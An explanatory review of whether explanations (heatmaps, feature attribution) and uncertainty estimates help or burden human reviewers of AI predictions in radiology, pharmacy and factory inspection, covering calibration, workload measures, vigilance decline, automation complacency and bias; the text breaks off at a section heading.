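# Do explanations and uncertainty estimates make human review of AI predictions more efficient or more burdensome?

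## What reviewers are shown, and how their effort and reliability are measured

In human review of AI predictions, a person, the reviewer, checks the output of an AI system and then makes or confirms the decision. Radiologists work this way with software that scores X-rays, pharmacists with software that identifies pills, and factory inspectors with software that searches photographs of circuit boards for faults. The simplest screens show only a prediction or a score. Developers often add an explanation, which is anything that indicates why the system made the prediction, or an uncertainty estimate, which indicates how likely the prediction is to be wrong. Both take time to read. Whether they are worth that time depends on what the reviewer then does differently, which researchers measure in several ways that do not always give the same result.

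Take a chest X-ray and a system that searches it for lung nodules, small spots that may be early cancer. On the plainest screen the radiologist sees the image and a score, 72 out of 100. A heatmap version keeps the score and lays a patch of colour over the upper right lung. An uncertainty version leaves out the colour and prints "72, plausible range 45 to 90". The fullest screen has the score, the colour and the range. (The numbers here are made up.)

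Radiology AI tools differ in what they show reviewers and in the score they count as positive. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2023) observed software in a Korean hospital that gives an abnormality score from 0 to 100% for each of eight kinds of lesion and draws a contour map on the image. It counts a score of 15% or more as a lesion. A Turkish product, the subject of *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, gives each finding a "confidence score" from 1 to 100, sets the threshold at 50, and draws an overlay only for positive findings. A score of 30 would therefore count as positive in the Korean hospital's software but negative in the Turkish product. The tool in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, which Italian radiologists used to grade lung damage from COVID-19,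 shows the most information. It displays an explanation map and a grade for each lung region, but the confidence levels appear only when the radiologist moves the mouse over them, so radiologists who never do this spend no time on them.

A prediction-only display in one study may be an uncertainty display in another, because a numerical score can already look like a statement about certainty. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), one group of radiologists saw only a score from 0 (certain lesion) to 100 (clear lung), and the study treated this as the opaque "black-box AI" condition. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) started from a bare diagnosis of breast ultrasound images and counted the probabilities for healthy, benign and malignant as a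 step up in explainability. It then added the location of the suspected tumour, and after that, areas of high and low confidence.

Some scores are not probabilities. The mammography software in *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* rates exams from 1 to 10, and its makers set the boundaries so that each category receives about a tenth of all normal exams. A score of 10 therefore doesn't mean that cancer is almost certain, since about 100 of every 1,000 normal exams receive it.

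### Where explanations come from

Grad-CAM is a common method for making heatmaps. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) applied it to two networks that label chest X-rays. One is a convolutional network, which builds up its answer from local patterns in the image. Its last stage turns an X-ray into a coarse 10 by 10 grid, with the values of 1,024 pattern detectors in every cell. Grad-CAM weights each detector by how strongly the score for a finding, such as pneumonia, depends on it. It then adds up the weighted values in each cell, discards the negative sums and stretches the grid over the image.

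Feature attribution is the more general idea of dividing the credit for a prediction among its inputs. LIME, one such method, blanks out patches of the image in many random combinations (1,000 in the work of Chapagai and colleagues), records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple linear formula whose weights give each patch its share. SHAP divides the credit using a rule from game theory. The shares can be shown as a heatmap for an image, or as a ranking for a table of patient data, perhaps with age above blood pressure. The methods can disagree. When Chapagai and colleagues measured how far each map concentrated on the chest, LIME correlated only weakly with the other two methods for the convolutional network (0.06 to 0.45). Senoner and colleagues' factory experiment used a different kind of heatmap, an anomaly map, which marks where a product deviates from a faultless one.

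Similar-case explanations show the reviewer earlier images that resemble the new one. The system in *Prediction of oxygen requirement in patients with COVID-19* keeps an atlas of images from its training set. It marks the suspicious feature in a new X-ray with a heatmap, then retrieves eight patches from the atlas that resemble the feature and four whole X-rays that resemble the new one overall. These twelve extra images may help the radiologist, but they take time to review. Text explanations are sentences that a language model writes about the image or the prediction. Chapagai and colleagues think they are promising because users can read and question the reasons, but want researchers to test whether they expose errors better than heatmaps do.

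### Uncertainty estimates and calibration

The uncertainty estimate that takes the least computation is the class probability, a number between 0 and 1 that a classifier's final layer already produces for each possible answer. Its usefulness depends on calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of predictions that are right. Suppose a system attaches 80% confidence to 1,000 predictions. It is well calibrated at that level if 800 are right, overconfident if 650 are, and underconfident if 900 are. Huang and Razavian (2026), in *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models*, define perfect calibration as P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1, which means that among the cases with stated confidence p, the prediction Ŷ matches the truth Y in exactly a share p of them. They add that no real system achieves this.

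Miscalibrated models are usually overconfident. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, notes that neural networks are more accurate than earlier models but also more overconfident, partly because their probabilities can overfit the training data while their error rate does not. Overconfidence encourages reviewers to accept the system's errors, while underconfidence leads them to check predictions that were correct. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) likewise says that underconfidence leads to overly cautious deferrals.

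To measure calibration with a single number, researchers sort predictions into bins by stated confidence and compare confidence with accuracy in each bin. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) lists the common measures. The expected calibration error averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each bin, and the maximum calibration error is the largest gap. If a model makes 600 predictions at 95% confidence and gets 510 right (85%), and makes 400 at 60% confidence and gets 240 right (60%), the gaps are 10 and 0 percentage points. The expected error is then 6 points and the maximum is 10. All of the miscalibration is in the high-confidence bin, where a busy reviewer is most likely to stop checking, and the expected error understates it.

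Engineers can correct part of this after training. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a single constant fitted on held-out cases, which pulls extreme probabilities back towards the middle. Huang and Razavian tried it on models for retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. It helped in some cases, but models that started out worse calibrated generally stayed worse calibrated than the others. Even a perfectly calibrated system may not help reviewers tell cases apart. Senoner and colleagues showed radiologists 50 X-rays, 7 of them with lesions. A system that gave every X-ray a 14% chance of a lesion would have been perfectly calibrated on this set, but it would not have helped the radiologists identify the 7 with lesions.

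Another way to estimate uncertainty is to run the same image through the network many times with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units so that each run uses a slightly different network. The more the answers vary, the less firmly the network's training has determined the prediction. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, drew 50 such predictions for each photograph of a filled pill bottle and showed pharmacists the results as a histogram, next to a list of pill features, each marked yes or no.

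Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of candidates, for example "nodule or scar". Developers take labelled cases that the model did not train on, called calibration cases, and compute for each a score s(x, y) that is high when label y fits image x badly. They choose a threshold q so that the true label scores at or below q in, say, 90% of these cases. For a new image, the screen lists every label that scores at or below q: C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}. A single label indicates confidence, with longer sets indicating more doubt. The method is attractive because, for any model, the set is guaranteed to contain the true label at least 90% of the time, provided new cases resemble the calibration cases.

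The guarantee holds only on average, however, which readers can easily miss. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, point out that the average is over many fresh calibration samples, whereas a hospital calibrates once and then uses the result for months. In their test on images of colon tissue, 19% of calibration samples with only 10 images gave sets that contained the truth less than 85% of the time. With 200 images the shortfall disappeared. The guarantee also averages over easy and hard cases. According to *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025), sets may reach 90% coverage by covering only the easy ones. If 900 of 1,000 X-rays are easy, and the sets contain the truth for all of those but none of the other 100, they meet the 90% guarantee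 even though they fail on every hard case, where the radiologist wanted help.

Three-zone labels are the coarsest option. Two thresholds divide the scores into zones such as "clear", "unsure" and "suspicious", and each zone can have its own action. Kladny and colleagues mention immediate action, further tests, and monitoring only. A label takes less time to read than a histogram, but two nearly identical scores on either side of a threshold get different labels. Thresholds chosen at one hospital also often work poorly at another. When Chapagai and colleagues moved their convolutional network from the hospital that supplied its training data to Stanford without changing its thresholds, the share of edema cases (fluid in the lungs) it caught fell from 42% to under 1%. The network still ranked the Stanford X-rays fairly well, but the cut-off was in the wrong place for them.

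### Heatmaps and wrong predictions

It is tempting to treat a sensible-looking heatmap as a sign that the prediction is right. For one common family of networks the mathematics shows why this goes wrong. If a network averages its final grid and applies a linear formula to the result, then the full map, negative values included, satisfies

sum of the map over all cells = number of cells × (score − constant).

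Two X-rays with the same pneumonia score therefore have the same total heat on their maps, whether or not either patient has pneumonia. Chapagai and colleagues call the map a spatial rearrangement of the evidence that the score already sums up. A confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence for the finding, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a true finding.

The researchers also tested whether the location of the heat could help separate correct flags from false ones, using 25,554 X-rays from the United States and Vietnam. Between 47% and 66% of the systems' flags were false, depending on site and network. They measured how often a correct flag had a more chest-centred heatmap than a wrong one, with 0.5 equal to chance, and did the same for the distance between the network's score and the alarm threshold. At the hospital that supplied the training data,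 the convolutional network's heatmaps scored 0.48 and distance from the threshold scored 0.65. In Vietnam, the heatmaps scored 0.62 and distance scored 0.69. Keeping only the more confident half of the Vietnamese flags cut the false share from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred heatmaps cut it to 50%.

No radiologist looked at heatmaps in this study, and a radiologist can notice more than the share of colour inside the chest. For example, a hot spot on a pacemaker wire is a good reason to doubt a prediction, but the study's measure would have counted it as plausible because the wire is inside the chest. A heatmap may also help simply by showing reviewers where to look so they can judge that spot by eye, but only experiments with people can settle whether it does.

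### Four meanings of workload

"Workload" can mean the time spent per case, how hard the work feels, the number of cases a person must review, or the follow-up checks that false alarms cause. The same display can lower some of these and raise others.

Time per case depends on when researchers start and stop the clock, even though it looks like the most objective measure. Shin and colleagues used the log of the hospital's image archive to measure the time from opening an X-ray to the same radiologist's transcription of the reading. Senoner and colleagues timed a yes-or-no answer on a web page. The averages were roughly 13 to 15 seconds in the hospital and 10 to 11 on the web page, but there is little point in comparing them because they measure different tasks. Shin and colleagues also discarded readings longer than 51 seconds as outliers, which removed 2,472 of 21,152 readings (12%). Some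 such rule is necessary because images stay open during phone calls, but it also removes any X-ray that puzzled someone for a minute. Shorter times can also be a bad sign, because automation complacency (checking a system less than its error rate warrants) and alert fatigue (dismissing warnings after many useless ones) both make people faster.

The standard measure of felt effort is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s. According to NASA, it combines ratings on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. *The Impact of Electronic Health Records on Family Physicians* describes two ways of scoring it. In the original version, people rate each scale from 0 to 100, then compare the scales in pairs to decide how much each should count. The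 "raw" version, now popular because it is quicker, takes the unweighted mean of the six ratings.

The plain mean can obscure changes in mental demand during screen work. Physical demand hardly varies for someone who sits and looks at X-rays, and if a display raises mental demand by 12 points while the other scales stay the same, the mean rises by only 2. The index is also less rigorously developed than its popularity suggests. HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires, scores it at 38% on a checklist of good practice in scale development. Some researchers use simpler measures; Rezaeian and colleagues, for example, had clinicians rate mental demand and stress on five-point scales after each block of ten images.

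The number of cases people review is a separate measure, which software can reduce by keeping some cases away from them altogether. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, the researchers calculated a "normality" score by subtracting the highest abnormality score from 100, and counted an X-ray as normal if its score passed a threshold. This kind of routing can use the same uncertainty estimate that another hospital would show on screen. Triage is a milder approach that changes the order of the queue without shortening it. The software in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* can either draw overlays for clinicians or work in the background and give each X-ray a priority.

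Follow-up checks are the easiest work to miss when measuring review effort. A false alarm may lead to a second look, a call to a colleague or a CT scan. Senoner and colleagues argue that an unneeded CT scan does less harm than a missed lesion, which is hard to dispute for a single patient. Over thousands of patients, however, the scans add up, and most of the time they take is spent by other staff, so timing the reviewer's work on screen doesn't capture it.

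### Accuracy when the system is right and when it is wrong

A reviewer can accept a wrong AI prediction, which is called overreliance, or reject a correct one, which is called underreliance. A single accuracy figure combines both errors, and their weights depend on the share of the AI's predictions that are wrong in the test cases.

Average accuracy can conceal changes in how reviewers rely on a system. In a study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists' balanced accuracy (the mean of the hit rates on X-rays with and without lesions) was 79.1% with the system's score alone and 83.8% with a heatmap. The gain came from reduced underreliance. With heatmaps, the radiologists followed 82.1% of the correct predictions, up from 72.4%, but overruled only 50.8% of the wrong ones, down from 57.7%. They caught fewer of the system's errors, but their average rose because the system was mostly right.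 Its published hit rates imply that it was wrong on just 5 of the 50 images, so the size of the drop in caught errors is uncertain and the drop had little effect on the average.

In Lester and colleagues' trial with pharmacists, the average result was in the opposite direction. Each of the 30 pharmacists judged 100 filled prescriptions with the system's help. Half saw only its checklist, and the other half also saw the histogram of its uncertainty.

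| What the system advised | Cases | Correct decisions, prediction only | Correct decisions, with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a correct fill (right advice) | 60 | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Reject a wrong fill (right advice) | 22 | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Reject a correct fill (wrong advice) | 16 | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Accept a wrong fill (wrong advice) | 2 | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All cases | 100 | 94.2% | 93.1% |

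The uncertainty display did better in three of the four rows but worse overall, because the row where it did worse holds 60 of the 100 cases. The totals are correct for this mix of cases, but the mix was artificial, because the researchers lowered the system's accuracy from over 98% to 79% so that pharmacists would see enough errors. The last row matters most to patients, since a mistake there lets the wrong medicine leave the pharmacy, but it also has the fewest cases. With 15 pharmacists judging two cases each, there were 30 decisions per group, so 83.3% against 76.7% is 25 correct decisions against 23.

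This problem is worse when few cases contain the fault (low prevalence). Lester and colleagues cite a dispensing error rate of 1.5% of prescriptions. At that rate, a pharmacist who accepted every prescription would be right 98.5% of the time but catch no errors.

### A break-even condition

The time costs fit into one line of arithmetic. Suppose that reading a display takes e seconds on every case. In a share p of cases it shortens the check by s seconds, for instance because a heatmap leads the eye straight to the spot. In a share q it triggers a further check of c seconds, because the colour or the stated doubt raised a question that would not otherwise have come up. The average time per case then changes by e − p·s + q·c, and the display saves time only if

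p·s > e + q·c.

In an invented example, e = 2, p = 0.8, s = 4 and c = 60, so the left side is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 seconds. If the display triggers a further check in 5% of cases, the right side is 2 + 0.05 × 60 = 5 seconds. The display then adds 1.8 seconds per case, or 30 minutes per 1,000 cases, even though it makes the work quicker four times out of five. If it triggers one in 1% of cases, the right side is 2.6 seconds, and the display saves 0.6 seconds per case, or 10 minutes per 1,000. The break-even point is q = 0.02, or one further check in 50 cases.

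False alarms can easily reach that level. The convolutional network of Chapagai and colleagues raised 656 false flags on 3,000 Vietnamese X-rays, about 0.22 per X-ray. If one false flag in ten led to an extra minute of checking, q would be 0.022, just past break-even. This calculation treats the whole AI system as the added display. For a heatmap added to an existing score, q would count only the checks that the heatmap itself prompted. Even with no false alarms, p·s must exceed e, so with these numbers the display has to speed up more than half of all cases to save any time.

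Excluding slow cases as outliers can make a net loss of time look like a saving. In the invented example with q = 0.05, a 51-second cut-off like that of Shin and colleagues would remove every case with an extra 60-second check. The remaining cases would be 1.2 seconds faster on average, so the measured result would be a saving, even though the department had lost half an hour per 1,000 cases. There is no sign that this happened in the Korean hospital, where the cut-off applied both with and without AI. Still, interpreting a result in seconds per case requires checking which cases the researchers excluded.

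The formula doesn't account for mistakes, so it treats four seconds saved the same whether the reviewer found the nodule sooner or stopped looking for one. Distinguishing the two requires measuring the reviewer's accuracy on cases where the system is wrong.

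## Laboratory and vignette research on complacency and declining attention

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force suspected that its radar operators got worse at spotting signals as a watch went on, and asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He had people watch a clock-like dial whose pointer moved in even steps and report its occasional double steps. Their detection rate fell by about 10% within half an hour and kept falling, more slowly, for the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

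Later laboratory studies found similar declines. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review from Dalhousie University, reproduces curves from three laboratories where a signal appeared about 30 times an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% of signals to 75%, and in the other two it fell from around 70% to just over 50% in 80 to 120 minutes. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Reminding hospital reviewers to concentrate after missed findings is therefore unlikely to help much.

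### Why people detect less over time

A falling detection rate can come from worse perception, from greater caution or simply from not looking. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began to apply to vigilance in the early 1960s, separates the first two. It assumes that every case produces some amount of evidence for a fault, and that the observer reports a fault when the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence from faulty cases and from sound ones, in units of their spread:

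d′ = (mean for faulty cases − mean for sound cases) / standard deviation.

Suppose a factory inspector starts a shift by catching 84% of faulty circuit boards and wrongly rejecting 16% of sound ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 2. An hour later, the inspector catches just under 70% of faulty boards. If the inspector has only become more cautious about rejecting boards, false rejections will have fallen to about 7%. If perception has worsened and d′ has halved, false rejections could have risen to 31%. If the inspector sees as well as before but passes one board in five without looking, the catch rate will be 67% and false rejections 13%. Applying the standard formulas to this last case would wrongly indicate a combination of lower sensitivity (about 1.6) and greater caution.

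Researchers have long disagreed about which of these happens. According to the Dalhousie review, Broadbent and Gregory found no fall in sensitivity in 1963 or 1965, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found in 1963 that it fell consistently in both easy and hard versions of their task. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked whether one was slightly larger. Correct detections and false alarms both tended to fall with time, but sensitivity did not change. The review suggests that some of the apparent loss of sensitivity may come from people looking away or daydreaming. This matters for screen design because a written warning that a case is doubtful might correct an over-cautious criterion but can't help a reviewer who has stopped reading the screen.

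### Rare targets

Vigilance experiments mostly use signals that disappear after a moment, whereas an X-ray stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives this as a reason to study rare targets separately in images that people can search for as long as they like. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) did this with cluttered pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed far more of the tools hidden in these pictures when few pictures had one, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate increased fourfold when prevalence dropped from 50% to 1%.

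People who search for rare targets demand more evidence before they report one. They also look at fewer objects in each image and answer "absent" sooner, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Some misses may be accidental, since a person who has pressed "absent" hundreds of times may press it again too soon. In one experiment, letting people correct their last answer removed the extra misses. But correction made only a marginal difference in later experiments when the search was difficult, according to *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, and mammograms are difficult to search.

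The effect also appears among specialists in their normal work. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the routine work of a hospital screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work and 12% in the session, according to a trade-press summary, *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because radiologists in a research session also know that someone will score them and have no clinic to run at the same time.

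People are much worse at detecting extremely rare targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players screen for illegal items. According to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those appearing less than 0.15% of the time.

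An AI system's errors can easily be this rare. In an invented example, a system screens 10,000 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, and flags 45 of the cancers along with 455 healthy exams. Of the 500 flagged exams, 91% are false alarms, so the radiologist gets a lot of practice dismissing them. The other 9,500 exams contain 5 cancers, a prevalence of about 0.05%, which is well inside the range where players missed most items. This suggests that reviewers will find it much harder to catch a good system's misses than its false alarms, but that is an inference, because none of the prevalence experiments described so far involved AI.

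Studies of AI support that include many diseased cases cannot settle this question. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) gave radiologists equal numbers of cancer and healthy exams, with and without AI. They chose this high prevalence to learn how it affects readers, but it is about a hundred times the prevalence in the example above.

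Researchers have had little success in removing the low-prevalence effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it stubborn. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task, including pairing up searchers and forcing slower answers. Only mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. In mammography, adding test cases with known answers did no better than having two people screen each image, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

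### Automation complacency

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation leaves people with the tasks they do worst. Engineers install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. If the computer works faster and uses more information than a person can follow, the operator can only judge whether its output looks acceptable. Operators also won't watch a system closely after it has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also warned against an early version of the idea of planting false AI predictions to keep reviewers alert, because operators who see the computer fail more often will stop trusting it.

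Bainbridge concluded that if operators must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient technically. This is an early argument for explanations. She also recognized that checking takes effort, citing a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators kept making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

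Bainbridge relied on reasoning and examples and did not run an experiment. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether people neglect automation that behaves consistently. Forty people used a flight simulator on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, an earlier report from the same laboratory by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), details what appears to be the first of the 1993 paper's two experiments, with 24 participants.

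Each participant kept a moving target centred with a joystick and managed fuel levels by hand, while software monitored four meters for faults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. When the software detected one, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key. The software always caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) for some participants and 9 (56.25%) for others, while for a separate group it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. All participants knew that the software was imperfect. The researchers told them to supervise it but to focus on the joystick and the fuel.

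The constant and alternating groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every block after that. After the first 40 minutes, participants with alternating software were catching more than 80% of its failures. Those with constant software caught a low share throughout. For the last 20 minutes the software was off, and participants had to find every fault themselves. The constant group improved but did not reach the alternating group's level.

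This work found that complacency depended on whether the software's error rate stayed constant. People often cite it as proof that more reliable automation makes people more complacent, but participants whose software missed 7 of every 16 faults did not differ significantly from those whose software missed 2. With 24 people split between the conditions, though, the study could have missed a moderate effect of reliability. The report also suggests that complacency could limit performance with software that is 99% to 100% reliable, but those levels are well above the ones it tested.

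Complacency disappeared in the experiment where watching the meters was the only task. Participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. A radiologist who only checks AI predictions may therefore be less prone to complacency than one who also answers the phone and supervises trainees. But the sessions lasted 30 minutes, about the point at which Mackworth's participants had begun to lose attention, so they can't rule out a decline over a full shift.

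### Automation bias among professionals

Complacency is a failure to check the evidence, while automation bias is a failure to weigh it properly. A radiologist is complacent if she skims the left lung because the software marked nothing there. She shows automation bias if she studies a shadow, decides it is a blood vessel, and then reports a nodule because the software marked it. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because either can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong prediction. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on how people allocate attention.

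The best-known test with radiologists is a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. In the experiment, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

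These drops overstate the harm done by wrong advice because they are measured against accuracy with correct advice, rather than with no advice. Some readers would presumably have misread some of the 12 mammograms without any suggestion. The 30% error rate was also high, so it is hard to know how radiologists would treat a system that is wrong in 1% of cases. They might trust it more, and they would have far less practice at overruling it.

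*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* has a better baseline, since nine readers judged the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the system falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 readings as unremarkable, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The numbers are small, but the pattern by experience resembles that in the mammography experiment. However, AI errors still considerably affected very experienced readers in that experiment, so experience may protect people better on some tasks than on others.

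Advice can also change how confident people feel without prompting them to look again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed the grade, they sometimes said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, but the main reason for changing only their confidence was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

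Following AI advice can still improve decisions on average. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images and then reconsidered with AI support. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. Automation bias can explain at most 13 of the 46, because in the other 33 the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct first answer. When the AI disagreed with them, clinicians accepted its diagnosis 79% of the time and were right in 96% of those cases. When they rejected it, they were right only 32% of the time. With a system this accurate, more scepticism would probably have caused more errors than it prevented.

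### Physicians who could see the outcomes

Reviewers might learn when to distrust a system if they saw the outcomes of their decisions. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered.

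In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered, regardless of their label. The 105 physicians treated 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones. They later rated the drug's effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 69.5 for "high" patients and 51 for "low" ones, when the correct answer was 50 for both. Neither their attitudes to AI nor their judgments of the system's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

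The drug was useless in the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still treated 78% of the patients whom the AI had labelled "high" and 37% of those labelled "low". They rated the drug at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was 0. The label explains the difference of about 20 points, but not the rating of 47 for patients whom the AI had marked as poor candidates. Vinas and colleagues attribute that rating to an illusion of causality, the tendency to credit a treatment when recoveries are common. Their earlier study with members of the public found similar results, so medical training did not stop physicians from relying on the label or crediting a useless drug.

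The evidence was less clear to each physician than it is in the averages. A typical physician in the first experiment treated about 27 patients labeled "high" and 17 labeled "low." With samples of that size, recovery rates can easily differ by 14 percentage points by chance. Only about three "high" patients went untreated, too few to show what happens without the drug. By following the labels, the physicians collected less of the information that could have shown the labels were unreliable.

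Vinas and colleagues also accept that the physicians may have been reasonable to defer to the system. They had no knowledge of the disease, and nobody had told them the system was experimental. Doctors are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and they might have had such a reason if the disease had been familiar. The researchers still think the effectiveness ratings, at least, should have followed the recovery rates. Their experiments are better evidence that people learn slowly from outcomes than that physicians overlook errors when they know how to examine the patient.

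### Counting the errors that remain

Someone who reads that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when a system improves may conclude that review has become less safe. This doesn't follow. Suppose an AI system processes 10,000 cases and is wrong in 5% of them. Reviewers who catch 80% of its 500 errors leave 100. If a better system is wrong in 1% of cases and complacent reviewers catch only 40% of its 100 errors, they leave 60. In general, with N cases, an error rate ε and a catch rate k,

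errors left = N × ε × (1 − k).

Even if reviewers caught none of the better system's errors in this example, 100 would remain, the same number as with the old system. Similarly, in the flight simulator, software that missed 2 of 16 faults left 2 uncorrected without human help, slightly fewer than the 2.1 that would have remained if the software had missed 7 and a person had caught 70% of them.

Reviewers do spend more time per error caught with the second system. At 15 seconds per case, reviewing 10,000 cases takes nearly 42 hours, which is about 6 minutes per error caught with the first system and over an hour with the second. An explanation that adds a few seconds to every case increases this time further, unless it also raises the catch rate.

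Reviewers can also overrule correct predictions. If they overrule 1% of them, they add 95 errors with the first system, for a total of 195, far fewer than the 500 it would make alone. With the second system they add 99, for a total of 159, more than the 100 it would make alone. Review of the better system reduces errors only if people overrule fewer than 0.4% of its correct predictions. In the ear study, clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis in 33 of the 801 assessments where they had first agreed with the AI, or about 4%. Some overrulings do little harm, however. A pharmacist who rejects a correctly filled bottle usually causes a second check, which takes time but doesn't hurt the patient.

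The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious and the error rate as fixed. If the improvements removed mostly harmless errors, the 60 that remain could be more dangerous than the earlier 100. A system that is wrong in 1% of cases at one hospital may also be wrong in 10% after a software update or a change of scanner. Reviewers who have become used to catching 40% of errors would then miss 600 in 10,000 cases, while more attentive reviewers who caught 80% would miss 200. The risk of such a change is the strongest reason to worry about complacency. The constant group in the flight simulator adjusted only partly when their software stopped working altogether, and a gradual deterioration would be harder to notice.

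### A lapse or a sensible use of attention

Whether complacency is a fault depends on what else people could do with their time. A check that takes time c is worthwhile when ε × k × L > c, where L is the harm from an uncaught error in the same units. With the better system above and 15-second checks, L must exceed 62.5 minutes of a reviewer's time. A missed cancer clearly meets that threshold, while a scratch on the casing of a cheap appliance probably doesn't. A person who checks appliances less carefully as the system improves is allocating attention sensibly, and the low-prevalence effect may arise for the same reason. The trade-press account of the mammography study describes the effect as probably adaptive in most circumstances, though perhaps not in medical screening.

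The flight-simulator experiment only partly supports this defence. Participants were told to focus on the joystick and the fuel, so it was reasonable to neglect the meters somewhat. But the alternating group caught far more failures without doing significantly worse on the other two tasks, which suggests that the constant group gained little from its neglect. People who allocate attention by error rate should also watch software that misses 7 faults in 16 much more closely than software that misses 2 in 16, but Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant sign that their participants did.

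## Experiments that add an explanation

Researchers can test what an explanation does by giving two groups of reviewers the same predictions and showing the explanation to only one group. Senoner and colleagues did this with factory workers and again with radiologists, measuring accuracy and time. Heatmaps made the factory workers much more accurate without measurably slowing them down. The radiologists benefited less, and in a different way.

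### Heatmaps on circuit boards

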